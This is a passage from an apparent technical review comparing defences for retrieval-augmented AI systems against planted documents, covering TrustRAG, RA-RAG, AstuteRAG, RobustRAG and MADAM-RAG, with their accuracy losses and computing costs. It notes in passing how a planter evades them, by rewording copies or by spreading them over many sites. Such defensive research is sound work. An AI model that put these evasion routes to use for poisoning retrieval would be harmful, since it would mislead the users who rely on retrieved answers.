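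Only TrustRAG checks for copies directly, and a planter can reword them to avoid detection. RA-RAG handles copies well when they are all on one site, because that site still gets only one vote, but it has no defence against a planter with many sites, for the reason Douceur gave.

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. A method that resists one planted document by requiring agreement will also discard a single honest document that is right. RA-RAG can prevent this in favourable cases. In one of its examples, a source with an estimated reliability of 0.89 gave the correct return date of a television series, while two sources rated 0.26 and 0.32 gave the same wrong date. RA-RAG chose the correct date, although a plain majority vote did not. The archive would still lose to nine sources of ordinary quality. With ten sources in all, a perfect record gives it a weight of 9, while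 nine sources with a reliability of 0.6 have a combined weight of 45.

### Lost answers and running costs

AstuteRAG is the only method here that clearly improved answers to ordinary questions. With a clean corpus, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 89 or 90 per cent for all five models in the *PURPOSE* trial, well above ordinary RAG, because the model could fill gaps in the documents from memory. That advantage would shrink or disappear for a company's internal records. The trial also included no genuine news, so a system that rejected every recent change would have resisted the attack perfectly while giving users outdated answers, such as the name of last year's chief executive.

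RobustRAG mostly kept its ordinary accuracy on short questions but lost more on biographies, where a general quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with Mistral-7B and the keyword version. It is also limited to questions that can be answered from a single document. If one page names the engineer of a bridge and another gives the engineer's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to work out where the bridge's engineer was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but have not tested this.

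The methods differ widely in computing cost:

- Source-aware reranking adds one multiplication per document.
- RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG with ten documents, because ten short readings cost less than ten long ones.
- RA-RAG would need a call to the model for every source, but it can consult them in order of reliability and stop once four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources this cut the average from 1,000 calls to about nine and lowered accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.768. The reliability estimates need further calls in advance.
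- MADAM-RAG needs up to 18 calls for five documents: five agents and an aggregator, over three rounds.

A searching agent would pay these costs again each time it retrieved new documents.
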